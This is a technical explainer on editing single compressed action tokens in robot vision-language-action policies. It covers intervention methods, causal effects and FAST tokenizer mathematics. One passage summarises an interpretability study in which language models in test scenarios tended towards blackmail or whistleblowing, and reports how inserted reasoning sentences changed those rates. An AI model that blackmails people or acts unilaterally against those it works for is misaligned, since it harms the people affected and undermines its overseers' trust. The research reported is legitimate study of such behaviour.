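# Editing single compressed action tokens in robot policies and the motion that results

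## Action tokens and the ways to intervene on one

A robot policy is a program that turns sensor readings into commands for a robot's motors. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built as a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs robot actions. Many VLAs produce actions the way a language model produces text, as a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Google's RT-1, which turned robot commands into discrete symbols, and RT-2, which tied such symbols to a model already trained on images and text and so introduced the VLA. An action tokenizer sits between the network and the motors. Its encoder turns recorded movement into tokens for training, and its decoder turns the policy's tokens back into movement.

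Newer tokenizers compress actions, so one token may carry information about a second or so of motion in several directions at once. Nobody can tell from the token alone what the robot will do with it. An obvious way to find out is to change the token and observe the motion. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models for years and found that the result depends heavily on what replaces the original token and what else they allow to change.

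### From camera image to movement

*OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up. Each command to the arm has seven numbers, covering the gripper's position, its orientation, and whether it opens or closes. The policy takes the two most recent observations and predicts the next 32 commands at once, a block of 224 numbers called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first 16 commands, discards the rest, takes a fresh observation and predicts a new chunk, a step known as replanning. Predicting a moderate number of commands beyond those the robot will carry out makes the early part of the movement steadier.

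Within a chunk, generation is autoregressive: the policy writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the observation and on every token already written. For a chunk of eight tokens T₁ to T₈ and an observation o, the probability of the whole string is

p(T₁, …, T₈ | o) = p(T₁ | o) × p(T₂ | T₁, o) × … × p(T₈ | T₁, …, T₇, o)

At each position, the network assigns a probability to every vocabulary entry, and the software either picks the most probable entry or samples one according to those probabilities. The chosen token affects the motion directly through the decoder and indirectly as input to the policy when it generates later tokens.

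Some VLAs lack one or both of these routes. One group predicts the continuous numbers directly, without tokens. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another group, which uses action tokens only as a training target. At run time a separate network produces the movement and the software discards the token predictions, so there is nothing to edit. The same paper introduces a scheme that emits tokens in blocks, and tokens in the same block cannot depend on each other.

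### When one token stops being one number

The simplest action tokenizers use binning. The tokenizer scales each command value to the range −1 to 1, divides that range into, say, 256 equal bins and records the bin number. Each token represents one command value at one time step, so the chunk above takes 32 × 7 = 224 tokens. Raising the tenth token by one changes the third value of the second command by 2/256, about 0.008, after decoding and leaves the other 223 values unchanged. Tokens 113 to 224 belong to the 16 commands that the robot drops. Editing one of these tokens cannot affect the arm, even if the policy rewrites every token after it, because those later tokens also belong to dropped commands.

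Binning is easy to interpret but slow. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues measured 517 milliseconds per chunk for a binned policy on an A100 graphics processor, compared with about 27 milliseconds for policies that generate eight tokens.

Compressed action tokens come from either fixed transforms or learned codebooks. Fixed transforms, of which FAST is the best known, apply a set mathematical formula to the chunk and then merge frequent patterns in the result. This reduced the LIBERO chunk to about 44 tokens on average. Learned codebooks come from training a neural encoder and decoder together to reproduce chunks through a small set of discrete codes. The learned tokenizers in the same tests used eight codes from a vocabulary of 1,000.

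On average, a FAST token accounts for about five of the 224 numbers and a learned token for 28. These averages are a little misleading because a compressed token can affect many time steps and several command values, and one command value can depend on several tokens. With binning, edits to the dropped commands left the executed half of the chunk unchanged, but an edit to a compressed token can change executed and dropped commands together.

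### What takes the token's place

Three kinds of edit are common. Ablating a token removes its information. Resampling draws another token from the policy's probabilities at that position, with the observation and earlier tokens unchanged. Patching copies in the token from the same position of a different run, such as one where the cup is on the other side of the table.

The terms for these interventions come from research on the inner workings of language models, where the usual target is an activation, one of the numbers that pass between a network's layers. Researchers in that field use the terms loosely. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "resample ablation" as another name for patching, because the replacement comes from a run on another input. Sampling a replacement from the model's own predictions on the same input is a different operation.

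Ablating a token is difficult because a token has no neutral setting. Deleting it moves every later token up one place, and with FAST the shortened string may not decode at all. Averaging, a common choice for activations, makes little sense for FAST tokens because their numbers are labels. The average of entries 200 and 400 is entry 300, which may stand for something unrelated. Some learned tokenizers provide a placeholder, or mask, but *OAT* masked only the tail of a string during training, so its decoder was never trained on a mask followed by real tokens.

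Li and Janson found in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) that a poorly chosen replacement value can do a lot of damage. They separate two sources of this damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the original value carried, and only this part measures what the component contributed. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement, which can make the network treat its input as a different one or push it into a state that no training input produced.

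To estimate how much damage comes from losing information and how much from inserting false information (spoofing), Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that hurts performance least. They compared it with the usual replacements in GPT-2 small, a language model, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zeros did, 33.0% of the damage from an average value and 17.7% of the damage from values taken from other inputs. The best constant contains no information about the input either, so the rest of the damage from the usual replacements must be spoofing. Read as measures of importance, the usual scores were therefore about three to nine times too high for the median component. These percentages come from one language model and one task, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for robot tokens,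 but the confusion between removing information and inserting false information applies to any replacement. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) likewise found that changing the corruption method could change the interpretation, and gave tentative evidence that some methods push a model outside its normal behaviour.

Resampling avoids much of this, because the policy could have produced the new token itself. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, ran the procedure on the language model GPT-3.5. At each token in one generated answer, they substituted every alternative the model had given a high enough probability, then let the model write the rest many times. They deliberately left out arbitrary substitutes. Replacing "hotel" with "coconut" in a story about a man waking up in a hotel would certainly change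 the story, but the model was never likely to write "coconut". Even among probable alternatives, they found single tokens, some of them punctuation marks, that changed the final answer.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares plausible and implausible edits to whole sentences in the reasoning that some language models write before they answer. It calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. The researchers inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into the models' reasoning in test scenarios where the models tended towards blackmail or whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other contexts had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail or blow the whistle. Sentences of similar meaning that the model had generated from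 that same context had a much larger effect, in some cases reducing the rate to zero.

Part of the explanation is in the text just after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no effect on the nearby reasoning, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. The shares that changed the plan outright were much closer, at 64.7% for handwritten sentences and 67.4% for resampled ones, so the local evidence is weaker than the evidence from final outcomes.

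An implausible replacement can therefore make an edit's effect look larger or smaller than it is. It inflated the effect in Li and Janson's tests and shrank it in those of Macar and colleagues, where the models often ignored the foreign sentence or soon overwrote it. For robot tokens, the direction of the error probably depends on which part of the system handles the edit. A decoder that applies a fixed formula will convert even an odd token fully into motion. A policy that must continue from that token might ignore it or might fail badly.

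Absence from the training data is a poor test of whether a token is implausible. Chen and colleagues found that robot policies routinely output token strings that never occur in the encoded demonstrations, and that these strings may still decode to valid actions. The probability the policy assigns to the token is a better test.

Patching has a different advantage, which is that the experimenter chooses what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying activations from one run into the other shows where the model processes the landmark, but not where it processes what the two prompts share. Similarly, copying tokens between two robot runs that differ only in the cup's position would show which tokens depend on that position. Patching a token that sets the same grip in both runs would have no effect, but this would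 not be evidence that the token is unimportant.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying a token from a successful run into a failing one tests whether that token is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a token from a failing run into a successful one tests whether the original was necessary. If a reach to the left needs two tokens to agree, restoring only one does not bring back the reach, but corrupting either one prevents it.

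A patched token can be natural on its own and still form an unnatural combination with the tokens around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, with (r, 0) and (0, r) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper calls such a departure harmless, for many purposes, when later computation ignores it, and pernicious when it activates pathways that natural inputs leave idle or changes behaviour in ways the experiment does not detect.

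Measuring how far an edited state lies from natural ones may not catch the pernicious cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting idle pathways in four language models. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model at identifying the interventions that got the right answer through a planted pathway. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models the problem looked rare, with at most 0.8% of successful interventions showing signs of it, but the rate was about 30% on one task for a search-based intervention on unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. Their detector can miss some cases, so the low figures may understate the problem. An edited token string that looks ordinary is therefore weak evidence that the policy responded to it in its ordinary way.

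### Three measurements of one edit

The chain from token to behaviour runs

observation → token i → later tokens → chunk → robot → next observation

with two further arrows. One goes from token i straight to the chunk, since the decoder uses every token. The other goes from the observation to the later tokens, since the policy consults the images throughout. The tokens before token i already exist when it appears, and the edit leaves them alone.

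Experimenters keep different parts of this chain:

| Measurement | Token i → chunk | Token i → later tokens | Chunk → robot → next observation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode-only edit | kept | cut | cut | direct effect on the chunk |
| Edit with continuation | kept | kept | cut | total effect on the chunk |
| Closed-loop effect | kept | kept if the policy continues from the edit | kept | effect on the episode |

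A decode-only edit changes token i, keeps all the other tokens at their original values and decodes the result. It does not need a policy, because a researcher can encode a recorded demonstration and edit one of its tokens. If the decoder has no randomness, comparing the edited output with the original once gives the exact effect of that replacement on that chunk.

An edit with continuation changes token i and lets the policy generate the tokens after it. If the policy samples tokens at random, two continuations will differ even without an edit, so the experimenter has to compare many continuations after the new token with many after the old one.

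Both measurements correspond to standard quantities in causal analysis. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applies to language models a distinction due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The natural direct effect of a change is the effect that does not pass through some chosen intermediate variable, and the natural indirect effect is the effect that does. Take the later tokens as the intermediate variable. Write D(t, m) for the chunk that the decoder produces from token i = t and later tokens m, and m(t) for the later tokens that the policy writes after t. Changing t to t′ then gives

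direct effect = D(t′, m(t)) − D(t, m(t))

total effect = D(t′, m(t′)) − D(t, m(t))

with averages over continuations if the policy samples. It is tempting to subtract the first from the second and call the remainder the indirect effect. The remainder is D(t′, m(t′)) − D(t′, m(t)), the contribution of the rewritten tokens with the new token in place. Pearl's indirect effect is D(t, m(t′)) − D(t, m(t)), which pairs the new continuation with the old token. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gives the general rule: the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from t′ back to t. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total when the decoder simply sums the contributions of its tokens, and in general they need not if it combines them in some other way.

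Direct and total effects can differ greatly. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that later layers made up for much of the loss. In the middle of the network, they reversed about 70% of the drop in the score of the word the model had been going to predict. That repair happens between layers as the model computes one word, but a policy could do something similar from token to token. Suppose a decode-only edit moves the end of a reach by 10 millimetres, but when the policy continues from the edit, its later tokens bring the end back by 7. The edit with continuation then moves it by only 3 millimetres. The later tokens could also build on the edit and take the arm to a different object, which would make the total effect much larger than the direct one.

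To measure the closed-loop effect, an experimenter lets the robot act on the edited chunk, observe and replan. In the set-up with 32 predicted steps, an edit to one chunk governs 16 commands before a new observation lets the policy correct the error or compound it. Editing one chunk differs from editing the same position in every chunk of the episode. An experimenter can also run a decode-only edit on the robot, in which case the edit affects the next observation but not the later tokens in the chunk. A closed-loop result is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the edit.

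Success rates can miss the effect of an edit, because tasks differ in how much error they tolerate. Chen and colleagues added noise of increasing size to the action chunks of a working policy. Success began to fall at fairly small errors on two tasks, Can and Square, but only at much larger ones on a third, Lift. An edit can therefore change the motion without changing the success rate. Small changes in success are also hard to detect. For *OAT*, Liu and colleagues ran every simulated task 250 times per policy, which at a success rate of 50% gives a standard error of about three percentage points on a single task.

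Most of the closed-loop evidence comes from a few benchmarks and datasets:

- LIBERO is a set of simulated manipulation tasks with written instructions, built to study how well a robot carries knowledge from one task to another.
- RoboMimic pairs simulated arm tasks with human demonstrations. Lift (raising a cube), Can (moving a can) and Square (fitting a square nut over a peg) belong to it.
- MetaWorld collects short simulated tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer, for research on learning many tasks at once.
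- RoboCasa simulates everyday jobs in kitchens.
- DROID is a large dataset of demonstrations on real robot arms, recorded in many different places, and researchers use it to train policies that they then test on physical robots.

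## What the mathematics of FAST predicts for one changed token

In principle, we can calculate how a decode-only edit to a FAST token changes the decoded chunk, without running an experiment. The only part of the tokenizer learned in training is the table that maps each token to a sequence of integers. The rest of the decoder is a fixed formula, so the calculation requires no other learned information.

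### From commands to tokens

*FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) encodes one second of movement at a time. The encoder first normalizes each command dimension so that the 1st percentile of its values in the training data becomes −1 and the 99th becomes 1. The paper uses percentiles because the occasional outliers in large robot datasets would distort a range based on the minimum and maximum. The decoder's cosine formula uses the same normalized units, in which a change of 0.1 is 5% of the range between the two percentiles.

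The encoder then applies a discrete cosine transform to each dimension separately. The transform rewrites the H commands of a chunk as a sum of H cosine waves, numbered from 0 to H − 1. Wave 0 is constant, wave 1 completes half a cycle over the chunk, wave 2 a full cycle, and so on. If a(t) is the command at step t, the coefficient for frequency k is

c(k) = s(k) × Σ a(t) cos(πk(2t + 1) / 2H), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1

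where s(k) is a fixed constant for each frequency.

Suppose an arm reaches forward over ten steps, speeding up and slowing down again, with normalized velocities of 0.16, 0.45, 0.71, 0.89, 0.99, 0.99, 0.89, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.16. With the constants in the released code, the coefficients come to 2.02, 0, −0.94, 0, −0.18, 0, −0.07, 0, −0.02 and 0. The encoder multiplies them by a scale of 10 and rounds, which leaves

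20, 0, −9, 0, −2, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0

Rounding is where the tokenizer loses information. A larger scale would keep more detail and cost more tokens.

An arm with seven command dimensions has seven such rows of ten numbers. The encoder flattens them into one list of 70, with the frequency-0 coefficients of all seven dimensions first, then the frequency-1 coefficients, and so on up to frequency 9. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) then replaces common runs in the list with single tokens. This saves a lot of space because most coefficients are zero after rounding. In DROID, one second is 15 steps of seven commands, and the resulting 105 coefficients fit into 29 tokens on average.

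Pertsch and colleagues considered one other order for the list, with all the frequencies of one dimension before any of the next. They put the low frequencies first because, they report, predicting the overall shape of the movement first gives "more stable policy rollouts". They publish no figures for that comparison. Their two ablations test something else: whether FAST also works with a different network, and what happens without BPE. (Policies without BPE did worse at clearing tables and folding shirts, though still better than policies with binned tokens.)

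FAST lists low frequencies first to suit the policy, which has to write the tokens one after another. The decoder returns every coefficient to its own frequency and dimension before computing any motion, so a coefficient has the same effect wherever it appears in the list. But the order affects which coefficients share a token. With low frequencies first, neighbours in the list usually belong to different dimensions at the same frequency. If the list went through one dimension at a time, neighbours would usually belong to the same dimension, and an edit to one token would more often stay within that dimension.

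The size of an edit depends on the constants s(k), but the paper's algorithm specifies only "DCT". In *processing_action_tokenizer.py*, a version of the tokenizer that FAST's first author uploaded for DROID, both the transform and its inverse are orthonormal, and the default scale is 10. Orthonormal means that s(0) = √(1/H) and s(k) = √(2/H) for every other frequency, so the squared coefficients have the same sum as the squared commands.

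*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) prints the transform without the scaling constants. This is probably a simplification, since Chan and Kao ran a released FAST policy. Taken literally, the printed formula would make one unit of frequency 1 twice as large, in squared terms, as one unit of frequency 0. The two are equal in the released code.

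### One coefficient changes the whole chunk

To decode, the software divides each whole number by the scale, multiplies it by its wave and adds up the waves. Raising the whole number for frequency k by n therefore changes the command at step t by

Δa(t) = (n / 10) × s(k) × cos(πk(2t + 1) / 2H)

The edit changes only one dimension. It adds a cosine wave to that dimension from the first step to the last, changing every step except those where the wave crosses zero. The wave does not depend on the other coefficients, so the same edit adds the same wave to a fast reach and to an arm that is standing still.

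A ten-step chunk is a realistic example because *Support for PI0+FAST*, a code change that added a FAST policy to the robotics library LeRobot, sets a default of ten predicted steps, of which the robot carries out five. The table shows, in normalized units, how adding one unit to a single coefficient changes such a chunk.

| Frequency | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Sum of steps 1–5 | Sum of steps 1–10 |
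|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0316 | 0.0316 | 0.0316 | 0.158 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.0442 | 0.0070 | −0.0442 | 0.143 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | −0.0425 | 0.0425 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0398 | −0.0203 | −0.0398 | −0.049 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.0070 | 0.0442 | −0.0070 | 0.023 | 0 |

Adding one unit to the frequency 0 coefficient raises every command by 0.0316. Adding one unit to the frequency 1 coefficient raises the first command by 0.0442, and the change then falls through zero in the middle of the chunk to −0.0442 at the last command. Because the transform is orthonormal, changing any one coefficient by n units produces ten command changes whose squares add up to (n/10)², which is 0.01 for one unit.

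Exactly half of the 0.01 falls in the first five steps, because the second half of each wave is a mirror image of the first, sometimes with the sign flipped. Changing any coefficient therefore affects commands that the robot executes, not only those it discards.

A one-unit edit is small. In the reaching example, rounding alone gave the decoded velocities a total squared error of about 0.004, so adding one unit to one coefficient disturbs that dimension somewhat more than rounding already had. Suppose the dimension is the velocity of one joint, the two percentiles are −0.5 and 0.5 radians per second, and the robot receives 15 commands per second. Over five executed steps, one unit on frequency 0 turns the joint by an extra 0.005 radians, which moves a gripper half a metre away by 2.6 millimetres. One unit moves it by 2.4 millimetres on frequency 1 and 0.4 millimetres on frequency 9.

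These distances depend on the normalization as much as on the token. Physical Intelligence, which developed the tokenizer, recommends percentiles on its *FAST* repository page, as does the LeRobot documentation page *pi0 fast*. The LeRobot code change instead defaulted to the mean and standard deviation, so one normalized unit equals one standard deviation of the command. The same token can therefore represent different movements in two policies that share a tokenizer. Even within one policy, equal normalized changes in two dimensions can differ a lot in physical size, because each dimension has its own range.

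### One token can change several coefficients

The formula describes individual coefficients, but each token stands for a run of consecutive coefficients in the flattened list. If the replacement token stands for the same number of coefficients as the original, every other coefficient keeps its place, and the change in the chunk is the sum of the waves for the coefficients that differ. If it stands for more or fewer, all later coefficients shift position, as Liu and colleagues point out in *OAT*, and this calculation no longer applies.

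In a list for D dimensions, consecutive coefficients of the same dimension are D places apart. A token that covers D numbers or fewer can therefore change several dimensions, but each at only one frequency.

For an arm with seven dimensions, of which the first is forward velocity and the last is the gripper, the seventh and eighth numbers in the list are the gripper's frequency-0 coefficient and the forward velocity's frequency-1 coefficient. If an experimenter replaces a token that stands for (−1, 0) in those places with one that stands for (1, 2), both coefficients rise by two units. The gripper command is then 0.063 higher throughout the chunk, while the forward velocity is 0.088 higher at the first step and 0.088 lower at the last. The edit changes both the gripper and the timing of the reach only because the two numbers are next to each other in the list.

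The experimenter cannot pick the new coefficients freely either. When the released code fits a tokenizer, it gives every whole number in the range its own token before BPE learns any merges. But the experimenter can replace a single token that covers several coefficients only with another that covers the same number of coefficients, and the default vocabulary has just 1,024 entries, so a token for the pair (1, 2), for example, may not exist.

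This probably gets worse towards the end of the string. The high-frequency coefficients there are mostly zero, and one token may stand for a long run of zeros that no other token matches in length. An experiment that tries random replacements and discards those that change the number of coefficients would then keep many edits to early tokens and few to late ones. Any average over the remaining edits would mostly describe the early part of the string.

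Some simple changes to the movement are out of reach of single-token edits altogether. Suppose a gripper command is −1 (open) for five steps and 1 (closed) for the next five. Its rounded coefficients are

0, −29, 0, 10, 0, −6, 0, 5, 0, −5

If the gripper closes one step earlier, they become

6, −27, −9, 6, 7, 0, −5, −3, 3, 4

Changing one command has changed all ten numbers. With seven dimensions, a token would have to span 64 of the 70 numbers in the list to change all ten. Unlike a binned tokenizer, FAST has no token for "close the gripper now".

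### The nearest measurements

No published study appears to have tested these predictions by changing one token of a complete FAST string and decoding the result, so all the figures above are derived from the formula and the released code. They could be checked on a laptop with a recorded demonstration.

The closest published test leaves out BPE. In *Beyond Reconstruction Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) applied an orthonormal cosine transform to LIBERO chunks of 16 steps and seven dimensions. They kept only frequencies 0 and 1, which gave 14 coefficients, and wrote each coefficient as one token with 256 levels. They then moved one token at a time up or down by one, two or four levels, decoded the chunk, and divided the size of the change (the square root of the summed squares) by the number of levels moved.

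For steps of four levels, this ratio averaged 0.0337. A four-level edit therefore changed the chunk by about 0.135, compared with 0.1 for one unit on one coefficient in FAST, although the two normalizations differ slightly. The ratio was almost the same, at 0.0336, for principal component analysis, which learns its basic patterns from the data and typically mixes several dimensions in each pattern. It was 0.0431 for an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses the chunk and reconstructs it. The autoencoder reproduced recorded motion more accurately than the other two methods, but its decoder was no less sensitive to a wrong token. In a nonlinear decoder like this, the effect of changing one token can also depend on all the others, so the simple sums that work for FAST can't be relied on.

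The test by Yang and colleagues cannot show whether early tokens matter more. They averaged the ratio over all 14 tokens without separating the two frequencies, and their tokenizer has no high frequencies to compare. They also spaced each coefficient's levels in proportion to how much it varied in the training data, so moving a more variable coefficient by one level changes the motion more. FAST uses the same step size for every coefficient, so a comparison by frequency in their tokenizer would not apply to FAST.

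Other experiments change more than one token's worth of information. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) decodes real FAST strings from only their first few tokens, and *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) sets the highest-frequency coefficients of demonstrations to zero before replaying them. Chen and colleagues evaluated a tokenizer component called Token Perturbation by decoding complete strings from a policy, some of them sampled at random, and comparing their errors, so their results do not isolate the effect of one token either.

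### Do early tokens fix the gross motion?

Measured by squared size, a one-unit change at frequency 9 alters a chunk exactly as much as a one-unit change at frequency 0. If early tokens have a larger effect, the decoder's formula alone does not explain it. The usual account of FAST, however, is that the early tokens describe the coarse movement and the later ones fill in detail. Liu and colleagues give this account in *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, and Chan and Kao base their steering method on the same idea.

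The coefficients' usual values explain much of this. Arms tend to move smoothly, and smooth movement has large coefficients at low frequencies and small ones at high frequencies. In the reaching example, setting frequency 0 to zero removes 20 units and changes the chunk by 4.0 in squared size, while setting frequency 6 to zero removes one unit and changes it by 0.01, 400 times less. Without frequency 0, the velocity would run from −0.48 at both ends of the chunk to 0.34 in the middle, so the arm would back up, move forward, back up again and finish where it started.

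Some tasks need little beyond the low frequencies. Yang and colleagues trained policies on frequencies 0 and 1 alone, and these succeeded in 86.2% of trials on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks they had seen in training. But not every command is smooth. In the gripper example, the coefficient was zero at frequency 0, the coarsest, and −5 at frequency 9, the finest. Deleting the first would have changed nothing, but deleting the second would have blurred the moment of closing. *FreqPolicy* (2025) also reports that the need for high frequencies varies between tasks.

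The argument from typical values covers edits that delete a coefficient or swap in one from another chunk, but not edits of a fixed size. It also assumes that zero is a sensible replacement, which is more reasonable for a coefficient than for a token, since most coefficients are already zero. Frequency 0 is the exception because it sets the average command, and replacing it with zero moves that average to the middle of the normalized range. For a joint velocity, this usually means roughly standing still, but for a gripper commanded by position, it means half open.

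Low frequencies have a different advantage when the commands are velocities or small increments of position. The arm's displacement is then the running sum of the commands, and the running sum of a fast wave never gets far from zero, because each push forward is soon followed by a push back. After m steps, one unit on frequency k (for k of at least 1) has displaced the arm by

(s(k) / 10) × sin(πkm / H) / (2 sin(πk / 2H))

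At the end of the chunk, m equals H, so the first sine is zero and the displacement is too. Frequencies above 0 therefore change the arm's route but not where it ends up, assuming the robot follows its commands exactly. In a ten-step chunk, one unit on frequency 1 causes a detour of at most 0.143, reached halfway through, compared with 0.023 for frequency 9. A detour can still matter if the arm meets an object on the way.

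Many robots replan before they finish a chunk. If the arm replans after five of ten steps, the detour from frequency 1 is at its maximum, and the arm never executes the remaining steps that would have undone it. Frequency 1 then shifts the arm by 0.143, nearly as much as the 0.158 from frequency 0, while frequency 2 has no net effect and frequency 9 shifts it by 0.023. Frequency 0 therefore no longer sets the displacement alone, though low frequencies still have larger effects overall.

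The effect of editing a token also depends on how many of the predicted steps the robot executes, which the token string does not specify. Pertsch and colleagues' DROID policy predicts 15 steps of joint velocities and executes either 8 or all 15. When it executes all 15, adding one unit to frequency 0 shifts the joint by 0.387, and changing any other coefficient produces no net shift. When it executes 8, one unit on frequency 0 shifts the joint by 0.207 and one unit on frequency 1 shifts it by 0.174. An experimenter who measures net displacement could therefore find that the same edit to frequency 1 has either no effect or almost as much effect as an edit to frequency 0, depending on the number of steps executed.

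Rounding errors at frequency 0 can also build up over an episode. In *ActionCodec2*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) encoded LIBERO demonstrations, decoded them and replayed the result without correction. FAST reproduced individual actions to within 1 millimetre, but the arm drifted about 40 millimetres over an episode, and 90% of the replays succeeded. If each chunk runs to its end, the rounding errors at frequencies 1 and above cancel in the commanded position, and only the error at frequency 0 carries over into the next chunk. That error is at most half a unit, but nothing in the tokenizer corrects it. This is an inference from the formula, since Dong and colleagues did not break the drift down by frequency. Unlike a replay, a policy that sees fresh camera images could correct some of the drift.

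None of this holds when the commands are target positions. Those commands do not add up, so only the last target the robot received matters at replanning. After five of ten steps, one unit on frequency 9 has moved that target by 0.0442, compared with 0.0316 for frequency 0 and 0.0070 for frequency 1. A real arm would smooth out some of this, since it cannot follow a target that jumps back and forth at every step. Still, the common view that late tokens encode fine detail partly assumes velocity commands, which policies do not always use. Even the DROID policy combines joint velocities with a target position for the gripper.

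Early tokens also influence the tokens generated after them, which decode-only edits don't capture. In a 29-token sequence, the policy conditions 28 tokens on the first and none on the last. This would give early tokens more influence on the motion even if every coefficient had the same typical size and the same effect on displacement.

Suppose an edit to the reaching example cuts the frequency-0 coefficient from 20 to 10 and leaves the rest unchanged. The decoded velocity drops by 0.316 at every step and becomes negative at both ends of the chunk, so the arm moves backwards there. A policy that continues from the edit might instead generate the coefficients of an ordinary reach at half speed, with about −5 in place of −9 at frequency 2. The arm covers the same distance over the full chunk in both cases because the frequency-0 coefficient is the same, but only the second movement resembles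 anything in the demonstrations.

The policy could also respond in other dimensions. All the frequency-0 coefficients come first, so after an edit to the first dimension's coefficient, the policy can still choose new averages for the other six, and it might send the arm to a different object. If the edit is to the seventh dimension's coefficient, the other six averages are already set. The two coefficients have the same frequency and can have the same effect when decoded, so any difference in their total effects would come from the order in which the dataset happens to list the dimensions.

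Training one policy on each flattening order would help separate the influence on later tokens from the other explanations, because the decoder produces the same motion from a given set of coefficients under either order. Pertsch and colleagues evidently made some such comparison before choosing their order, but they published no figures, so the size of the difference is unknown. Chan and Kao's results on a real robot come from edits with continuation, so typical coefficient size, displacement and the influence on later tokens all contribute to them.

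## Token sequences that fail to decode

Many single-token edits to a FAST string produce no motion because the decoder rejects the edited string. A chunk of H steps with D command dimensions needs exactly H × D coefficients. FAST's tokens stand for runs of coefficients of different lengths, so a string of them can contain too many or too few. Strings that a policy generates can fail for the same reason, even without editing.

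Liu and colleagues distinguish tokenizers by whether their decoders are total or partial functions. A total decoder returns a valid action chunk for every token sequence. Binning has a total decoder, since every bin number stands for a command value. So do learned tokenizers with a fixed number of tokens, because the neural network outputs a chunk of the same size whatever codes it receives. FAST's decoder is partial, meaning some token sequences have no output.

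Byte-pair encoding does not cause this problem in language models because text has no required length. Liu and colleagues give the example of the tokens "apple" and "a", which can follow the same words even though one adds five characters and the other adds one.

### One missing coefficient

Take a chunk of four steps and two command dimensions, forward velocity and the gripper, which needs eight coefficients. The arm moves forward at 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, while the gripper command is −1 (open) for two steps and 1 (closed) for the next two. With the transform and scale in the released code, the rounded coefficients are 12, 0, −4, 0 for forward velocity and 0, −18, 0, 8 for the gripper. The flattened list alternates between the two dimensions, starting from the lowest frequency:

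12, 0, 0, −18, −4, 0, 0, 8

Suppose three tokens stand for (12, 0, 0), (−18, −4) and (0, 0, 8), making eight coefficients in total, which the software arranges into four rows of two. If the first token is replaced with one that stands for (12, 0), only a zero is lost, but the seven remaining coefficients cannot fill the four rows, so decoding fails.

An obvious repair is to add a zero at the end. The decoder then accepts the list, but every number after the edit has moved up one place:

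| Frequency | Forward velocity, original | Forward velocity, padded | Gripper, original | Gripper, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −18 | −18 | −4 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The arm now receives the values that should close the gripper. Its forward velocity becomes −0.36, −0.41, 1.61 and 1.56, so it moves backward for two steps and then forward at twice its intended top speed. The gripper command runs from −0.26 to 0.26, so the gripper stays about half open.

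With seven dimensions, a shift of one place moves most coefficients to the neighbouring dimension at the same frequency. Those from the first dimension move to the last, one frequency lower. A shift of seven places leaves every coefficient in the correct dimension but at the wrong frequency. If the string is too long, the coefficients shift the other way, and truncating the list removes those pushed past the end. Liu and colleagues call this a spectral shift and argue that the robot should stay still rather than execute a chunk decoded from a shifted list.

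Their warning applies mainly to mistakes near the start of the string. The end of the list is mostly zeros, and if a policy ends with 19 zeros where it needed 20, adding a zero restores the intended list exactly. Padding can therefore be harmless or cause violent motion, depending on where the mistake occurred, and the total count is not enough to locate it.

### How often policies get the count wrong

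Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared FAST with their own tokenizer in *ReAT*, which provides the clearest measurement of decoding failures. They trained a FAST policy to stack buckets with a real arm, then ran it offline on 300 windows of recorded observations from nine held-out demonstrations. Each action chunk had 16 steps of seven commands, so it needed 112 coefficients.

All 300 demonstrated chunks decoded after encoding, but most of the strings the policy generated did not. When the software sampled each token from the ten most probable options, 263 of the 300 strings (87.67%) were invalid. When it always took the most probable token, 251 (83.67%) were invalid. Every invalid string had the wrong number of coefficients.

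Removing unlucky sampling barely helped, so it is not the main cause. The 300 windows come from only nine demonstrations, so many of them probably overlap, which makes the percentages less precise than they would be with 300 independent windows. But no reasonable correction for this overlap would make these failures rare.

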